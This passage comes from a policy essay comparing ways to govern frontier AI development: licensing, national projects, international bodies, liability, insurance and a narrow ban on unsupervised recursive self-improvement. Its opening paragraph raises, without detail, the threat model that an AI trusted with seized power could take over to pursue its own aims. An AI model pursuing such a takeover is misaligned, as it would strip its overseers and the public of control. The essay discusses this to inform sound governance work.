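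A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* connects this danger to losing control of AI. Someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with that power, which would make it easier for an AI with its own aims to take over. If so, a project created to prevent one disaster could make another more likely.

A licensing agency is less dangerous in this respect because it has no models of its own. But an agency that can refuse any licence could shut down every developer except one, and so create a single project without a vote in Congress.

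### Capture and lost dissent

Central authority can also fail because the people who run it serve the wrong interests. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, until Congress divided these duties in 1974 because they conflicted. A Department of Artificial Intelligence that ran a national project would have the same conflict.

Several authorities are safer than one if each can stop a dangerous model, but less safe if a developer can choose the most lenient. Suppose each authority has a 10 per cent chance of approving a dangerous model because the developer has too much influence over it. If the developer needs approval from three independent authorities, the chance that the model gets through falls from 10 per cent with a single authority to 0.1 per cent. If the developer needs only one of the three to approve, the chance rises to about 27 per cent.

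Aviation shows the value of having more than one authority. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The US regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. After the second crash, the Chinese and European authorities grounded the aircraft before the US regulator did. Independent authorities corrected the mistake, but only after both crashes, and a response that late could not prevent an irreversible disaster.

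A single project may also ignore people who disagree with its leaders. Many Manhattan Project scientists justified their work by the danger of a German bomb, but they continued after Germany's defeat. Bostrom recounts how the physicist Leo Szilard argued for demonstrating the weapon over an unpopulated area. The government used it on cities instead. Scientists who later favoured international control had little influence, because they no longer controlled decisions about the bomb.

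Researchers can lose knowledge in the same way. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader blamed slow progress in nuclear fusion on a faction that won most government funding for a single design, the ring-shaped tokamak reactor. Another replied that fusion had to wait for better materials and electronics, and that its difficulty had caused the centralisation. The case does not establish that centralisation slowed the research. Slower progress in AI could also be an advantage if it gave people more time to make AI safe, though bureaucracy might delay safety research as much as other work.

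### What older international bodies suggest

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines six considerations in light of the history of international organisations. It finds that political power and efficiency favour a central body, while slowness and the difficulty of combining wide membership with strict rules count against one. A central body's effect on forum shopping and policy coordination depends on its design.

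Their example of political power is the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules were so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking them. The example is weaker now because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges, leaving the WTO unable to decide appeals since December 2019. A central body for AI would probably depend just as much on the support of its strongest members.

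The efficiency argument for centralisation still holds. Hundreds of overlapping environmental treaties strain poorer countries, which have to send delegates and reports to each one. AI governance has a similar problem because few people can evaluate a frontier model. An international body could pool their work without having any power to forbid development.

Slowness is an even greater problem now. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on tariff cuts, while a later round with 125 parties took 91 months, almost twice the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A few states could move faster, but the United States and China have not agreed on any limits. A central body can also be slow to change. Cihon and colleagues cite the International Labour Organization's failed reforms in the 1990s. They also cite the accusation that companies had too much influence over the World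 Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic.

The Paris climate agreement illustrates the choice between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators kept its legal obligations light so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval. Even with light obligations, the United States has since left, rejoined and left again. In AI, wide membership matters less at first, because the leading developers are in few countries. A strict agreement between the United States and China would cover most of them, though both countries have strong reasons to refuse.

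Forum shopping means choosing the organisation most likely to give the desired result. Rich countries moved negotiations over intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, where they obtained the rules they wanted. Campaigners against landmines left a slow UN forum and obtained a ban treaty in 1997. The landmine case is a poor model for frontier AI because the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and an AI ban without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the work it was meant to stop.

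Policy coordination can develop without a central body, but slowly. Separate trade agreements merged into the WTO over several decades. Environmental treaties had less success. For example, the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and governments took decades to correct this. Some AI rules have converged. The EU's AI Act and the Sanders bill both use a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and several US states have copied California. But developers can avoid these rules if they can work in a country without them.

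Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be valuable, but a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation because it might block better attempts. The history up to 2026 supports shared testing and agreements among a few states more than it supports a universal authority.

### The options compared

The table gives rough judgements, assuming that governments enforce each option competently. "Speed" means how soon an option would affect a developer's behaviour once a government or company decided to use it.

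| Option | Speed | Information needed | Effect on irreversible harm | Main way to evade it | Concentration of power | Ease of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency | Months to years | Risk of each model | Can prevent it at home | Hidden or foreign work | High | Moderate, if courts can overrule it |
| Single national project | Years | Its own models' risks | Removes domestic rivals, not its own mistakes | Foreign projects | Very high | Low |
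| International authority | Many years | Chips and tests worldwide | Could prevent it everywhere | Secret state projects | Very high if it can forbid | Very low |
| Liability | Years, unless fear of lawsuits works sooner | Cause and size of harm | Weak | Bankruptcy | Low | Moderate |
| Insurance | Months | Each client's risk | Weak above the policy limit | Going without cover | Low if insurers compete | High |
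| Disclosure and audit | Days to years | Access inside companies | Gives warning | Vague promises, lenient auditors | Low | High |
| Taxes and permits | Months to years | Use of computing power, likely harm | Some, if there is a firm cap | More efficient training | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| Public money | Months to years | Proof of care | Weak | Relabelling ordinary work | Low to moderate | High |
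| Competition policy | Years | Market behaviour | Uncertain | Minority stakes | Usually reduces it | Low after a merger |
| Pacing agreement | Weeks to months | Rivals' conduct | Strong while it lasts | Secret work or withdrawal | Moderate | High |
| Bargains between states | Years | Foreign chips and tests | Strong if states can verify them | Secret projects | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Several law-makers | Some act quickly | Depends on the rules they choose | Limited outside their borders | Moving abroad | Low | High |

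Most of the options best able to prevent irreversible harm also concentrate the most power and are the hardest to correct. Pacing agreements and bargains between states concentrate less power, but their members can leave. A government could try to limit the danger of central power by using it only where a mistake could be irreversible.

### A narrow ban in a dispersed system

Forethought suggests two mixed designs. A single project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share slightly less advanced models with companies that would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several projects could continue, but each would need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. A ban on one dangerous activity would centralise control less than either design.

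Suppose Congress banned only unsupervised recursive self-improvement. AI agents could help to design a more capable successor, but a person would have to approve each large training run, and outside evaluators would first have to test the agents. The law could work as follows:

1. Owners of large data centres report big training runs and admit inspectors.
2. A federal agency assigns evaluators to developers at random from several independent organisations.
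3. If the evaluators find a breach, the agency can stop the run. A court reviews the order within two weeks.
4. The agency must let every developer that meets the published conditions proceed, and it has no power over prices, products or other research.
5. The law expires after three years unless Congress renews it.

All other decisions would remain dispersed. Courts would award damages, insurers would price risk, states would set their own reporting deadlines, and companies would choose their models and customers. If the agency wrongly allowed a training run, a state could still investigate and a victim could sue.

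The two-developer example shows why unsupervised self-improvement might need a ban when ordinary carelessness does not. A developer gains 25 from speed, so an expected penalty of 30 deters it from rushing. But suppose unsupervised self-improvement offers an even chance of dominating the market permanently, which the developer values at 1,000. The expected gain is 500, so a developer with only 400 in assets would go ahead even if it were certain to lose them all.

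If inspectors stop 95 per cent of attempts, the expected gain falls to 25. A fine of 100 for each stopped attempt costs the developer 95 on average, so each attempt carries an expected loss of 70. When inspectors enforce the ban by stopping most attempts, a fine that the developer can afford is enough to deter it. Some attempts may still escape detection, and some developers may not respond to expected losses.

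One reader in the LessWrong discussion would probably call this centralisation already. They argued that a government that decides who may train which models, when and how has centralised development, even if several companies remain. A Forethought author replied that "centralisation" should mean that only one project trains models from scratch. The agency here would partly decide how developers train models, but not who may train them or for what purpose. That distinction holds only while the agency's conditions are public and the same for everyone.

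Developers would still dispute what the ban covers. They already use AI to write code, test ideas and prepare data, so agents could do nearly all the work while a person approved each run without understanding it. Agents could also improve the software around a model without training a new one. The Sanders bill shows how easily a ban can expand. It would also restrict systems that could help to create superintelligence, which might include a good programming assistant.

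A computing threshold would make the ban clearer, but it would need regular revision, as a cap on computing power would. If developers needed only a third as much computing power each year for the same result, a run that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Congress could lower the threshold and cover more universities and small companies, or leave it unchanged and miss dangerous runs. If Congress let the agency set the threshold, the agency would gain some power over who needs permission.

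Safety research would be just as contentious, because agents that learn to make their successors more reliable may also make them more capable. Exempting it would encourage developers to mislabel other work as safety research, as a tax exemption would, while a strict ban could stop research that makes AI safer. Evaluators could decide individual cases, but developers would dispute every refusal, and large companies could better afford to do so.

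The ban would also apply only in the United States, so Congress would face pressure to weaken it unless other governments adopted something similar. But China would have to concede less in an agreement on one activity than in a general limit on AI, and inspectors would see fewer secrets.
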